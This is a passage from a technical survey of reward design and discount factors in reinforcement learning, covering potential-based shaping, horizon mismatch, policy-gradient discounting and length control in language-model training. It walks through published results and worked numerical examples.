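A further experiment compared three rewards on a chain of 60 states: goal reward, step cost, and a combination of +1 at the goal and −1 everywhere else. A linear program had chosen the combination from rewards between −1 and 1. The agent starts at the left end, can move left or right, and has to reach the right end. The discount factor was 0.95 and all estimates started at zero. The measure of learning speed was the number of steps on which the agent's highest estimate belonged to the correct action.

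The action gaps were about 0.0024 for goal reward, 0.0485 for step cost and 0.0509 for the combination. These match the gaps at the left end of the chain, 59 moves from the goal, where moving left leaves the agent in place. In this set-up, where rewards belong to states, the gap there is γ⁵⁹(1 − γ) for goal reward, γ⁵⁹ for step cost, and the sum of the two for the combination. The agent learned at similar speeds with step cost and with the combination, and more slowly with goal reward.

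The result agrees with Koenig and Simmons, but it is weak evidence that the action gap was the cause. A goal reward of 20 would also give a gap of 0.0485. But if Q-learning started with all estimates at zero, it would make the same choices as with a goal reward of 1, given the same random draws, because every estimate would be 20 times as large. The optimistic starting point better explains the step cost's advantage.

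Their other tests suggest that the design of the rewards matters even when the agent receives some reward on every step. When they placed a subgoal at every third state and gave each a reward of −0.7 instead of the usual −1, the agent learned more slowly than with the combination and no subgoals. It learned much faster when the subgoal rewards gradually rose towards the goal. When they gave every state its own reward, a set chosen by the linear program worked far better than a set with an action gap near 0.

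Subgoal rewards can also change the task. Zhai and colleagues show that subgoal bonuses an agent can collect only once per run reduce the computation needed to find a route to the goal. In one 4 × 4 grid, value iteration needed three rounds instead of eight. But when several routes pass different subgoals, the agent may no longer find the shortest one.

### Hints that cancel out

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a way to add hints without this risk. The designer gives each state a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds

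γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for every move from s to s′. This is **potential-based shaping**. Over a run of T steps from s₀ to s_T, the additions come to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

because each potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the exit has a potential of zero, every run that reaches it gains exactly −Φ(s₀). This depends only on where the run started, so the ranking of routes stays the same. Ng and colleagues also prove that any other kind of addition may change the optimal policy in some environment, unless the designer knows more about the environment.

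A similar-looking hint can reward the robot for going in circles. Suppose the robot earns 0.5 for each step that brings it closer to the exit and loses nothing for moving away. Stepping out of the alcove brings it closer, so it can step in and out forever and earn 0.5 on every lap. If the hint came from a potential, the robot would lose as much by stepping into the alcove as it earns by stepping out, at least when γ = 1.

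In the undiscounted maze, take Φ to be minus the distance to the exit. It is −4 at the start, −5 in the alcove and −9 in the first cell of the long corridor. Each step towards the exit now earns 1, so the robot receives useful information long before it escapes. The totals, however, are still equal:

| Route | Added rewards | Exit reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short corridor | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Long corridor | −5 + 9 = 4 | 1 | 5 |
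| One lap of the alcove, then the short corridor | −1 + 1 + 4 = 4 | 1 | 5 |

The same holds for every potential that is zero at the exit. Shaping subtracts Φ(s) from the value of every action in state s, so it can change how values differ between states but not the gap between two actions in the same state. At γ = 1, the gap at the start of the maze therefore stays 0. A designer who wants only short routes to be optimal has to change the objective, for example by adding a discount or a step cost.

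### The potential at the end of a run

If the final state's potential is not zero, the term γ^T Φ(s_T) remains, and it can depend on the route. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two terminal states, worth 0 and 100. If their potentials are 1,000 and 10 respectively, entering the first earns 1,000γ and entering the second earns 100 + 10γ. The agent then prefers the state worth 0 whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

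A single exit can also cause a problem. At γ = 0.9, giving the exit a potential of −2 changes the return of a T-step run to 0.9^(T−1) × (1 − 1.8), minus the constant Φ(s₀). The term in brackets is negative, so the return rises as T grows, and the robot does best never to leave.

Grześ extends the rule to runs that a time limit cuts short, with or without discounting. The state the robot is in when time runs out counts as terminal for that run, so its potential at that point must be zero, even if the same state has another potential in other runs. Suppose the undiscounted maze uses the distance potential and has a limit of 9 steps. Without this correction, a robot one step from the end of the long corridor would finish with a total reward of 3, and a robot in the alcove with −1, although both failed to escape. With the correction, both finish with 4, compared with 5 for an escape.

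### Shaping as a choice of starting values

Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a shaped learner makes the same updates as an unshaped learner whose estimates start higher by Φ(s), so the hints affect learning as a better first guess would. In the undiscounted maze, a robot with the distance potential and estimates starting at zero takes the short corridor by its second run at the latest, and then keeps to it if it always follows its highest estimate. As in the unshaped maze, continued exploration would eventually make all three openings tie again.

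Matignon and colleagues also found that adjusting the initial value estimates was safer than using an ordinary distance reward. When they penalised the mouse by the square of its distance to the cheese, measured as if there were no walls, it learned to walk into dead ends near the cheese and got stuck there. Raising the initial estimates near the cheese sped up learning without this problem, because the mouse's experience gradually overrode them.

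The equivalence also means that shaping can work badly if the estimates start at the wrong values. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, used the correct values V* as the potential on a 25 × 25 grid. This should be the most helpful potential, because the best action then has a shaped value of 0 and every worse action has a negative one. Yet when the estimates started at 1 or −1, the agent still had not learned the task after 100,000 steps. Starting at 1, it had to try every action before it could identify the good ones, and starting at −1, it settled on whichever poor action it happened to try early. When the estimates started at 0, the agent soon performed well but took a long time to become stable, and a slightly pessimistic start removed that delay.

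Initial estimates are hard to control in a neural network, so Müller and Kudenko suggest adding a constant to the potential of every non-terminal state instead. The constant doesn't apply at terminal states, so it can produce a large reward or penalty on the last move. This may lead the agent to seek any ending or avoid them all until it has learned more.

Discounting can also make a hint penalise a step in the right direction. At γ = 0.9, moving from a potential of 10 to a potential of 11 gives a reward of 0.9 × 11 − 10 = −0.1. Later rewards make up for this penalty, but an agent that has just started learning has not seen them yet.

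## Training with one discount factor and judging by another

Many engineers treat γ as a setting of the learner, like the size of its updates. They train an agent with γ near 0.99 and score it by its undiscounted total reward, as Vasan and colleagues did with their robots. This approach doesn't require anyone to believe that a reward loses about 1% of its value with each step of delay. The designer tries several discount factors and keeps the one whose agent scores best.

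Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, distinguish the evaluation discount factor, which is part of the task, from the planning discount factor, which the agent uses to compute its policy. If the agent has an exact model of its environment, the only possible benefit of planning with a lower factor is saving computing time. If it has estimated the model from data, a lower planning factor can produce a better policy, even when that policy is judged by the higher evaluation factor.

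### Why a shorter horizon can help

Errors in a model compound over long plans. Suppose a robot has made one kind of move ten times without trouble and concludes that it always works, when in fact one in twenty such moves ends the run. The robot's prediction is off by 5 percentage points for a single move, but by 40 for a plan that needs ten in a row. If the plan earns a reward of 1 on its tenth step, discounting at γ = 0.9 reduces the value of that reward to 0.387, so the error in the plan's value shrinks from 0.40 to 0.16.

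With the states, actions and rewards fixed, a lower γ also means that fewer policies can be optimal under some set of transition probabilities. At γ = 0 only one can be, barring ties, because the agent takes the highest immediate reward regardless of which state follows. Jiang and colleagues prove that the set of such policies never shrinks as γ rises. With ten states and two actions, it eventually contains at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies, unless every state offers the highest reward.

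The proof slows the environment down by giving every move an 8/9 chance of leaving the agent where it is. An agent with γ = 0.9 then ranks all policies in the slowed environment exactly as an agent with γ = 0.5 ranks them in the original. Any policy that is optimal in the original at γ = 0.5 is therefore optimal in the slowed environment at γ = 0.9.

An agent with many candidate policies is more likely to pick one that looks good only because of faults in its model. This is overfitting, and Jiang and colleagues bound its cost. Write γₑ for the evaluation factor, R for the largest reward, n for the number of times the agent has sampled each action in each state, and N for the number of policies counted above. With probability at least 1 − δ, the agent's loss compared with the best policy is at most

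R(γₑ − γ)/[(1 − γₑ)(1 − γ)] + [2R/(1 − γ)²] × √[ln(2|S||A|N/δ)/(2n)]

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. The first term is the bias, the price of planning for the wrong horizon, which disappears at γ = γₑ. The second is the variance, the price of an inaccurate model, which grows with γ and shrinks with more data. The γ that minimises their sum therefore rises as data accumulates.

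The bound is too loose for choosing γ in practice. With ten states, two actions and γₑ = 0.99, no policy can lose more than 100R. At γ = 0.9 and 95% confidence, the bound falls below 100R only after about 2,700 samples of each action in each state, if it covers all 1,024 deterministic policies.

The experiments needed far less data. Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random tasks of this size and let the agent estimate each one from 5 to 50 runs of ten steps. Planning with a γ below 0.99 could beat planning with 0.99, and the best γ tended to rise with the number of runs. They measured the loss in the true task with γₑ = 0.99. An agent with a perfect model could not have gained from a lower γ by that measure, so the advantage must have come from errors in the estimated model.

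How much an agent loses by planning with a short horizon depends on the environment. Jiang, Singh and Tewari, in *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, study this loss for exact models, where bias is its only source. Lefebvre and Durand (2024), in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, extend their analysis to estimated models and measure the loss at the Blackwell discount factor. If actions don't affect the next state, an agent loses nothing by planning with γ = 0. For example, a shop could safely use γ = 0 if its recommendations don't affect what customers do later. Lefebvre and Durand also conclude, more tentatively, that short horizons may suit agents that see only part of their state.

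### A lower γ as a penalty on large values

Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, work out what a lower γ does inside temporal-difference learning, a common method of estimating values. After each step, the agent adjusts its estimate V(s) in proportion to the error r + γV(s′) − V(s), where r is the reward and s′ the next state. This error equals

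(γ/γₑ) × [(γₑ/γ)r + γₑV(s′) − V(s) − ((γₑ − γ)/γ)V(s)]

The factor in front changes only the size of the updates, and the factor on r only rescales the rewards. The last term pulls every estimate towards zero, and the rest is ordinary learning with γₑ. A penalty of λV(s)² with λ = (γₑ − γ)/(2γ) would have the same effect as the last term. Lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.9 corresponds to λ = 0.05. Machine learning engineers often use such penalties, called regularisation, to stop a model from fitting noise.

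The penalty acts only in states that appear in the data, so Amit and colleagues expected it to help less when the data covers the states unevenly. Their tests on random 4 × 4 grids confirmed this, and also showed larger gains when data was scarce. On these grids, a standard penalty on the size of the learner's parameters worked about as well. They then trained neural networks to control simulated robots and scored the networks by undiscounted return. With 200,000 steps of experience, the best γ was around 0.99. With less experience it was generally lower, although results varied widely between robots.

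The equivalence also means the penalty changes the goal. Both versions of the learner make identical updates, so with unlimited data both learn the values for the lower γ.

### Rewards that lie further apart

*Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Samiei, Precup and Masset, 2026) tested how the best discount factor, γ, depends on the layout of the rewards. The agent collected 40 items of equal value on a grid, with 20 scattered around a point at each end. The paper compared ten discount factors from 0.5 to 1 and scored the agent by the undiscounted total. When the scatter had a standard deviation of 1 to 5 cells, the best γ was 0.938, a horizon of about 16 steps. At 6 to 10 cells, it was 0.969, or about 32 steps. Higher discount factors also did better when there were fewer items.

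Surprisingly, training with γ = 1 did not give the best score, even though it matches the scoring exactly. This may be partly because the agent's state included only its position and direction, not which items it had already taken, so the agent couldn't distinguish a full cluster from an empty one. Predictions about distant clusters would then be unreliable, and Lefebvre and Durand's argument for short horizons would apply.

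Samiei and colleagues also built an agent that learns values for several discount factors at once and learns how much weight to give each. It earned 36 to 40 points out of 40 over three different tasks in succession, comparable to the best single discount factor for each task. In the third task, however, five runs gave more weight to discount factors that did worse on their own.

### When the trained policy is optimal for the wrong goal

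In another of Samiei and colleagues' examples, an agent at a fork can go left for an immediate reward of 10, or right for successive rewards of 0, 50 and −50. The right branch totals 0, so the agent should go left if the designer cares about the total. With a discount factor γ, the right branch is worth 50γ − 50γ², which is more than 10 for every γ between about 0.28 and 0.72. An agent trained with a γ in that range can learn its values perfectly and still earn 0 instead of 10.

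Yin, Wen and colleagues (2024) argue in *Bridging the Gap between Total and Discounted Return Maximization in Reinforcement Learning* that raising γ, the obvious remedy, may fail when the agent can revisit states. In their example, an agent in the first of two states can wait or move to the second, for a reward of −1 either way. From the second it can leave for a reward of −1 or go back for a reward of γ. Each lap adds γ − 1 to the undiscounted total, so the total falls without limit if the agent circles forever. But a discounted agent in the second state values a lap at γ − γ × 1 = 0 and leaving at −1, so it circles for every γ strictly between 0 and 1.

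The example works at every γ only because the reward for going back changes with γ. If that reward is fixed at 0.9, leaving becomes the better choice above γ ≈ 0.966. If it is fixed at 0.99, the threshold is about 0.997. In any fixed finite environment, some γ below 1 is high enough, by Blackwell's theorem. But the less reward each lap loses, the closer γ has to be to 1, and Yin and colleagues point out that values near 1 make training slow and unstable.

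They also derive a bound on how much total reward a discounted learner can lose. It has three terms, two of which vanish as the learner's errors shrink. The third is proportional to L(1 − γ), where L is the length of the longest possible run, and training doesn't reduce it. When the agent can circle forever, L is infinite and the bound places no limit on the loss, though this doesn't prove that the loss is large.

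One proposed remedy is to change the value of the terminal state, which is normally 0. If it is V_T instead, a run that ends on step T gains γ^T × V_T, as it would from a non-zero potential at the terminal state. A negative V_T therefore penalises early arrivals more than late ones. Under the undiscounted total, every run that ends would gain the same amount, so the ranking of those runs would not change.

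In the two-exit maze at γ = 0.88, the robot takes the near exit although the far one has the larger reward. Setting V_T to −0.2 at both exits makes the far route worth 0.577 and the near one 0.562, so the robot takes the far exit. Any V_T between about −2.27 and −0.15 has the same effect, but below −2.27 the robot's best policy is never to leave. Yin and colleagues derive safe ranges for some classes of problem, but to use them the designer needs to know the largest and smallest rewards and how likely the agent is to reach the end. When all rewards are negative but unequal, their theorem rules out only the worst policy.

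Their other remedy changes the recorded rewards. The algorithm sorts past runs by undiscounted total and assigns them discounted returns in the same order, with a minimum gap between good runs. It then adds the same amount to every reward in a run to produce the assigned return. In simulated control tasks, this improved every agent trained at γ = 0.97. On two tasks with runs of up to 8,000 steps, it ended with better results than ordinary training at both 0.99 and 0.999. These results come from five training runs per setting. The method guarantees the right order only among recorded runs, and it can give the same move different rewards in different runs, so the best policy for the altered data may not be the best one for the task.

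### The missing factor in policy gradients

Policy gradient methods often contain a further mismatch. Let Sₜ and Aₜ be the agent's state and action after t steps, and let Q be the discounted action value. The gradient of the expected discounted return from the start is

E[Σₜ γᵗ Q(Sₜ, Aₜ) ∇log π(Aₜ|Sₜ)]

Common implementations instead follow

E[Σₜ Q(Sₜ, Aₜ) ∇log π(Aₜ|Sₜ)]

Q discounts later rewards to their value at step t, and the factor γᵗ discounts them from there to the start of the run. The common formula omits this factor. It agrees with the correct formula at γ = 1, the case Lee and Ryu's proofs cover. At γ = 0.99, a choice made after 500 steps has a weight of 0.0066 in the correct formula and 1 in the common one. An agent trained with the correct formula would learn almost nothing from the second half of a 1,000-step run, so a designer who cares about the whole run has a reason to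 drop the factor.

In 2014, Philip Thomas drew attention to the missing factor and showed that in continuing tasks a version of the common update follows the gradient of the average reward, under the strong assumption that the policy does not affect how often the agent visits each state. He left open whether the update is in general the gradient of some other objective. *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?* (Nota and Thomas, 2019) proves that the update need not be the gradient of any function.

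Their proof uses a task with two choices. The agent first continues with probability p or stops, and if it continues, it claims a reward of 1 with probability q. Each probability has its own parameter. If p′ and q′ are the derivatives of p and q with respect to those parameters, the possible updates are:

| Update | First parameter | Second parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient of the discounted return, γpq | γp′q | γpq′ |
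| Common update | γp′q | pq′ |
| Gradient of the undiscounted return, pq | p′q | pq′ |

The common update weights the reward by γ at the first choice and by 1 at the second. For a smooth function, differentiating by one parameter and then the other gives the same result in either order. Here the two orders give γp′q′ and p′q′, which differ for every γ below 1, so no function has this update as its gradient.

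The mismatch is harmless in this task, since the common update still pushes p and q towards 1. Nota and Thomas therefore built another task, in which γ is 0 and the agent must use the same probabilities in every state. At the first choice, action A earns 1 and action B loses 1. At the second, A loses 2 but then earns 100, while B earns 2 but then loses 100. Always choosing A earns 99 in total. With γ = 0, however, A appears better by 2 at the first choice and B appears better by 4 at the second. The common update gives the two choices equal weight, so the agent learns to choose B everywhere and totals −99, the worst possible result under both the discounted and the undiscounted return. The correct formula counts only the first choice, so the agent learns to choose A.

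Neural networks also share parameters between states, and Nota and Thomas explain that similar failures are possible at γ = 0.99 in longer tasks. All eight popular algorithms they checked left out the factor, and only one of the eight papers mentioned the omission. In an October 2026 revision, they add that the theorem doesn't settle how complete algorithms behave, because these also change the update in other ways. The same question arises for language models trained with a γ below 1.

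Nota (2022), in *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods*, partly defends the common update by treating it as an approximation to the undiscounted gradient and proving that its error is at most a constant times 1 − γ. In the two-choice task, the error is exactly (1 − γ)p′q, in the gradient component for the first parameter. If the designer raises γ towards 1 at least as fast as the step size shrinks, the method regains the usual guarantee that the undiscounted gradient goes to zero. The agent may still stop at a policy that small changes cannot improve but larger ones might.

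Others defend the practice because of its results. Zhang, Laroche and colleagues (2020), in *A Deeper Look at Discounting Mismatch in Actor-Critic Algorithms*, compared the common update with the correct one in PPO, a popular policy gradient algorithm. On simulated robots, the common update did better in 8 of 12 tasks, even when they scored both by discounted return. They suspected that late steps help the network learn useful features. To test this, they added a second policy that shared layers with the first but was never used to act, and they used late steps only to train the shared layers. This did better than the correct update in all eight tasks and roughly matched the common one in five.

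They then reversed the sign of every reward after the point where γᵗ fell below 0.05, which is about 59 steps at γ = 0.95. Training on late steps now reinforced the wrong behaviour, and the common update, which drops γᵗ, performed much worse than the update that keeps it in 10 of 12 tasks. Dropping γᵗ therefore helps when good behaviour late in a run resembles good behaviour early on, but can make performance much worse when it doesn't.

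### Telling better learning from a changed goal

A higher score at a lower γ can mislead if training stops early. In the maze where the shortcut succeeds 90% of the time and the long corridor always does, the corridor is the better route above γ ≈ 0.983. A robot trained at 0.97 may quickly learn the shortcut while a robot trained at 0.99 is still failing most of its runs. With enough data, the second robot escapes every time and the first stays at 90%. Designers can check for this by adding data, because any benefit the lower γ brings to learning should shrink as estimates improve, while the loss from changing the goal remains.

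In small environments, researchers can also compute the best policy for each γ exactly and score it by the measure they care about. If the best policy for a lower γ scores as well as the true optimum, lowering γ hasn't made the optimal policy worse by that measure, and any advantage in training comes from easier learning. This test is possible on Jiang and colleagues' random tasks, but not on the simulated robots, because nobody knows their optimal policies.

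For such tasks, Zhang and colleagues varied the difficulty of learning separately from the goal. They first confirmed that PPO did best with a γ below 1 in its value estimates, even though they scored it by undiscounted return. They then replaced discounting with the total reward over the next H steps. When the network learned only the totals for horizons up to H, the best H was usually below 1,024, although runs could last 1,000 steps. When the network always learned the totals for all horizons up to 1,024, and the agent used only the one for H, 1,024 was nearly always among the best choices. If a short horizon had given the agent a better goal, it should have kept its advantage in the second test. The result suggests that short horizons helped because they were easier for the network to learn.

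## What language-model training shows

Developers usually train large language models, the programs behind chatbots, without a discount. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly all training frameworks set γ = 1 and that researchers have rarely tried other values. A correct answer therefore earns the same reward whatever its length, just as escaping the undiscounted maze earns the same reward however long it takes.

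### Text generation as an MDP

Yang and colleagues describe a language model's writing as an MDP. The state is the prompt plus everything the model has written so far, and each action adds one token, which is a word or piece of a word, from a vocabulary of perhaps 128,000. The chosen token is always added, so the only randomness is in the policy, which is the model itself. The episode ends when the model produces an end token or reaches a length limit. In mathematics and programming, a checking program then gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and all earlier tokens receive 0.

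With γ = 1, the expected return is the model's accuracy. The model can never revisit a state within a run, because each token makes the text longer. The length limit also makes every policy proper, so the model can't circle forever as the robot could. But it can still take unnecessary steps, such as checking the same sum five times, and the objective doesn't discourage them unless they risk pushing the answer past the limit.

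Long answers take computing time and keep users waiting, but they can be necessary because models solve hard problems by writing out intermediate steps. Cutting tokens therefore often risks a wrong answer, which makes it more like taking the shortcut with the pit than choosing the shorter of two safe corridors.

### Equal credit for every token

**Group relative policy optimisation** (GRPO), a common training algorithm, has the model write several answers to the same prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. Suppose two of eight answers are correct, with a reward of 1 for each correct answer and 0 for each wrong one. The average is 0.25, so the correct answers are 0.75 above it and the wrong ones 0.25 below. The usual version divides these differences by the group's standard deviation, 0.433, to get "advantages" of about 1.73 and −0.58. Training then makes the tokens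 of the correct answers more likely and those of the wrong answers less likely.

*On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu, 2026) derives GRPO from the policy gradient. With γ = 1 and a reward only at the end, the return from any token onwards is the final reward. Older methods subtract an estimate of the value at that point in the answer, which requires training a second network. GRPO instead subtracts the average reward for a group of answers to the same prompt, so every token in an answer gets the same advantage, whether it belongs to the decisive step or to a filler phrase. If all the answers in a group are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

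Equal credit does not by itself favour long answers. If a filler phrase has no effect on accuracy, the training updates that make it more likely and those that make it less likely cancel on average.

### Length changes caused by the algorithm

Answers nevertheless often grow or shrink during training. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, trace part of this to the original GRPO algorithm, which divides each answer's contribution to the update by the answer's length. If two correct answers have the same advantage, a token in a 100-token answer gets ten times the weight of a token in a 1,000-token answer, so training favours short correct answers. The same division weakens the penalty on each token of a long wrong answer, so training also favours long wrong answers over short ones. The net effect on length depends on how often the model is right.

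GSPO, a variant of GRPO, also limits updates for whole answers at a time. In practice this removes more wrong answers than right ones, so the push towards short correct answers dominates. When Liu, Yin and colleagues trained the same model with both algorithms, changing nothing else, its answers got longer under GRPO and shorter under GSPO.

One correction to GSPO multiplies each answer's contribution by its length. With this correction, the average answer grew from 2,611 to 3,940 tokens in one model and from 6,757 to 11,014 in a larger one. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 11.8% to 14.7% in the smaller model and from 76.7% to 83.6% in the larger. The training data also affected length, since adding harder mathematics problems stopped answers from collapsing under GSPO. A change in length during training is therefore weak evidence about what the objective rewards.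 To isolate the effect of a discount, researchers have to keep the algorithm and the data fixed.

### Discounting the reasoning

Ayoub and colleagues did this in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, which also contains the proof that a γ close enough to 1 puts success first and length second. They trained four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters with GRPO, with and without a discount. The discounted reward was

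γᴷ × (1 if correct, 0 if not) + a reward for correct formatting

where K is the number of tokens the model spends on reasoning. The tokens of the final answer do not count towards K. When the researchers discounted the whole response, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell by about 0.5% to 1%. The model sometimes left out formatting that the checker required, or dropped zeros from long numbers.

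The factor γᴷ multiplies the reward for the whole answer, so every token still gets the same credit, as it should under the correct discounted policy gradient when the only reward comes at the end. The method therefore avoids the error of leaving out the factor γᵗ, which affects many policy gradient algorithms.

Ayoub and colleagues set γ as far below 1 as they could without lowering accuracy on the training problems, but they do not list the values they chose. They also limited how far each update could move the model, because a model that changes too fast under a discount can learn to stop early and lose its ability to reason. Models trained with a discount write shorter answers, so they train on less text. Where this mattered, the researchers evened out the total amount of text by changing the number of answers per prompt.

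| Model and test | Correct, γ = 1 | Correct, discounted | Tokens, γ = 1 | Tokens, discounted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 91.06% | 91.07% | 218 | 170 |
| Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | 80.87% | 81.07% | 125 | 109 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH | 64.80% | 64.55% | 491 | 385 |
| Phi-4, AMC 2023 | 51.00% | 61.00% | 1,134 | 716 |
| Phi-4, Olympiad | 36.91% | 35.67% | 1,060 | 708 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, Olympiad | 35.13% | 34.76% | 798 | 684 |

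The discount shortened answers in all twelve combinations of model and test, by 13% to 43%. Accuracy fell in three of them, all shown in the table. The largest gain, 10 points on AMC 2023, amounts to four problems out of 40. It may also come partly from the extra answers per prompt, since Mishra and colleagues found that larger groups speed up learning. The evidence that discounting shortens answers is therefore stronger than the evidence that it improves accuracy.

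In a further test on a smaller model, stronger discounting shortened answers more but could lower accuracy. To avoid that loss, the per-token discount factor has to be very close to 1. For Qwen2.5 7B on GSM8K, cutting answers from 218 tokens to 170 would offset a loss of 4.3 percentage points of accuracy at γ = 0.999, but only 0.4 points at γ = 0.9999. Even 0.9999 is too low for much longer answers. If a model is right 90% of the time with 10,000-token answers, halving their length would increase the discounted reward as long as accuracy stayed above 55%.

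Even with γ very close to 1, the pressure to shorten answers may not be small. Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet (2026) point out in *Learning When to Think* that GRPO can magnify tiny differences in reward when it divides by the standard deviation. Suppose a group has two correct answers, of 200 and 220 tokens, and γ = 0.9999. Their rewards are 0.9802 and 0.9782, but after the division their advantages are about +1 and −1, the same as if one answer had been right and the other wrong. Without a discount, this group would have no effect. Kassenaar and colleagues subtract the average but skip the division, so small differences in reward stay small.

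### Fewer turns in a guessing game

A language model can also work as an agent that takes turns with its environment. It writes a message or uses a tool, reads the result and continues. Researchers can then apply the discount once per turn instead of once per token.

*GEM* (Liu, Sims and colleagues, 2025), a collection of training environments, tests the effect of discounting on a guessing game. The agent has to find a hidden number from 1 to 50 and learns after each guess whether the number is higher or lower. If the only reward is 1 for finding the number and the game allows 50 guesses, counting up from 1 is optimal at γ = 1, although it takes 25.5 guesses on average. At γ = 0.9, counting up has an expected return of about 0.20, compared with about 0.67 for binary search, which halves the remaining range with each guess.

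Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, was trained with several discount factors. Lower values led to fewer turns and moved the agent towards the reported optimum of log₂ 50, or about 5.6 turns. A perfect binary search does slightly better, averaging 4.86 guesses, because it sometimes hits the number early. The result clearly demonstrates the incentive, but the case is unusually favourable because the fastest strategy in this game is also certain to succeed.

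Liu, Sims and colleagues note that developers often apply GRPO to such tasks by treating the whole interaction as one action, which fixes γ at 1. Some then adjust the maximum number of turns to make the agent efficient. *SeeUPO* (Hu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) proves that comparing rewards within a group gives unbiased gradients only without discounting, which is a further reason to set γ to 1. The proof does not rule out the method of Ayoub and colleagues, which formally keeps γ at 1 and gives a smaller final reward for a longer answer.

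### When extra turns are useful

In *ProCredit*, Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that discounting harms agents on longer tasks. They trained models of 4, 9 and 35 billion parameters on AppWorld, a simulation in which an agent carries out requests across several apps, such as moving a wake-up alarm and switching off the other alarms. Automatic checks test whether the agent has met the request.

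They object that a discount acts as a "length tax". An extra turn in a run delays every later reward by one turn, so at γ = 0.95 earlier turns get 5% less credit for those rewards. The reduction is the same whether the agent wasted the extra turn or used it to look up something it needed.

Ma and colleagues took training groups in which every run had succeeded and averaged the credit over each run's turns. At γ = 0.95, the shortest run had the highest average credit in 92% to 94% of groups, depending on the model's size. When they recalculated the credit for the same runs at γ = 1, the share fell to between 5% and 16%.

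Discounting is supposed to favour the shortest successful run. It becomes harmful if the model learns to skip turns that a task needs, and the success rates suggest that this happened. With the 9-billion-parameter model, discounting cut the average run on hard tasks from 31 turns to 24 and the success rate from 19.4% to 9.8%. Success also fell from 78.7% to 64.8% on medium tasks and from 95.2% to 88.6% on easy ones.

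Ma and colleagues instead reward progress and leave γ at 1. They run the task's checks after every turn and give the agent a reward of 0.5 times the change in the fraction of checks passed. If a task has three checks, a turn that satisfies one more gets about 0.17, a turn that undoes one gets about −0.17, and a turn that only reads information gets 0. One part of each turn's credit is based on how the run's total score compares with those of other attempts at the task, and the other on the rewards from that turn onwards.

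This is close to potential-based shaping, except that the potential at the end of a run is not set to zero. A failed run that passes two checks therefore scores higher than one that passes none, so the model can learn from groups in which every attempt failed. Ma and colleagues prove that any successful run still outscores any failed run of the same task, and that the optimal policies stay the same if some policy is certain to succeed.

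The table gives the percentage of tasks completed on the standard test, averaged over three training runs.

| Model size | GRPO | ProCredit, γ = 1 | ProCredit, γ = 0.95 | γ = 0.95 only where every attempt succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 66.3 | 71.5 | 68.5 | 71.7 |
| 9 billion | 72.8 | 78.2 | 68.2 | 73.6 |
| 35 billion | 75.0 | 78.7 | 65.1 | 74.3 |

The last column is the most informative because it shows the results of an attempt to use discounting only as a tie-breaker. This still lowered the score by more than 4 points at the two larger sizes. Even when a model succeeds at a training task eight times, the habits of its shortest attempt evidently may not work on other tasks.

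The benefit of rewarding progress is less certain for large models. It added 4.1 points over the best outcome-only method at 4 billion parameters, but only 0.2 at 35 billion. Rewarding progress also leaves the original tie in place. A turn that changes nothing gets the same credit as the turn after it, and the runs were about as long as those under GRPO. A designer who wants fewer turns still needs another way to reduce them.

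The results are strong evidence against γ = 0.95 on these tasks, but they don't rule out values closer to 1, which Ma and colleagues did not test. At 0.95, ten extra turns are worthwhile only if they raise the chance of success from 0.5 to about 0.84. At 0.995, a rise to 0.53 is enough. The discounted version also had conflicting objectives, as Ma and colleagues acknowledge, because it still compared runs without discounting. It assigned credit to each turn using the common update that drops the factor γᵗ. An agent that maximised the discounted return exactly might therefore behave differently.

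### Length penalties and token limits

Most developers who want shorter answers keep γ at 1 and change the reward. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) gives a simple example, in which a correct answer of L tokens earns 1 − λL and a wrong one earns 0. The paper also reports that naively combining length and correctness often lowers performance.

For short answers, this penalty is almost the same as a discount with 1 − γ = λ. If λ is 0.001, a correct answer of 100 tokens earns 0.900 with the penalty and 0.905 with the discount. At 1,200 tokens, the penalty makes the reward −0.2, so a correct answer is worse than a wrong one. The discounted reward is 0.301 at that length and stays above zero at any length, so a correct answer is always better than a wrong one.

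Some penalties apply to wrong answers too. *OrderGrad* (2026) describes a GRPO baseline that subtracted a length-proportional penalty of up to 0.2 from every answer's reward. The model performed poorly and its output collapsed. When every answer in a group is wrong, such a penalty gives shorter wrong answers a higher reward, which may have contributed. A discount gives every wrong answer a reward of 0, whatever its length, so it creates no such incentive.

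Penalizing long correct answers too harshly can also reduce accuracy. *ExpThink* (2026) tested a 1.5-billion-parameter model with no reward for correct answers that it counted as too long. Accuracy fell to 7.9% on AIME 2024 and 43.6% on MATH-500, far below the model's scores before this training, because the model wrote very short answers that were mostly wrong. Under a strict token limit, a correct answer that exceeds the limit also gets no reward. Yang and colleagues describe gentler versions, in which developers tighten the limit in stages or increase the penalty gradually as an answer runs over.

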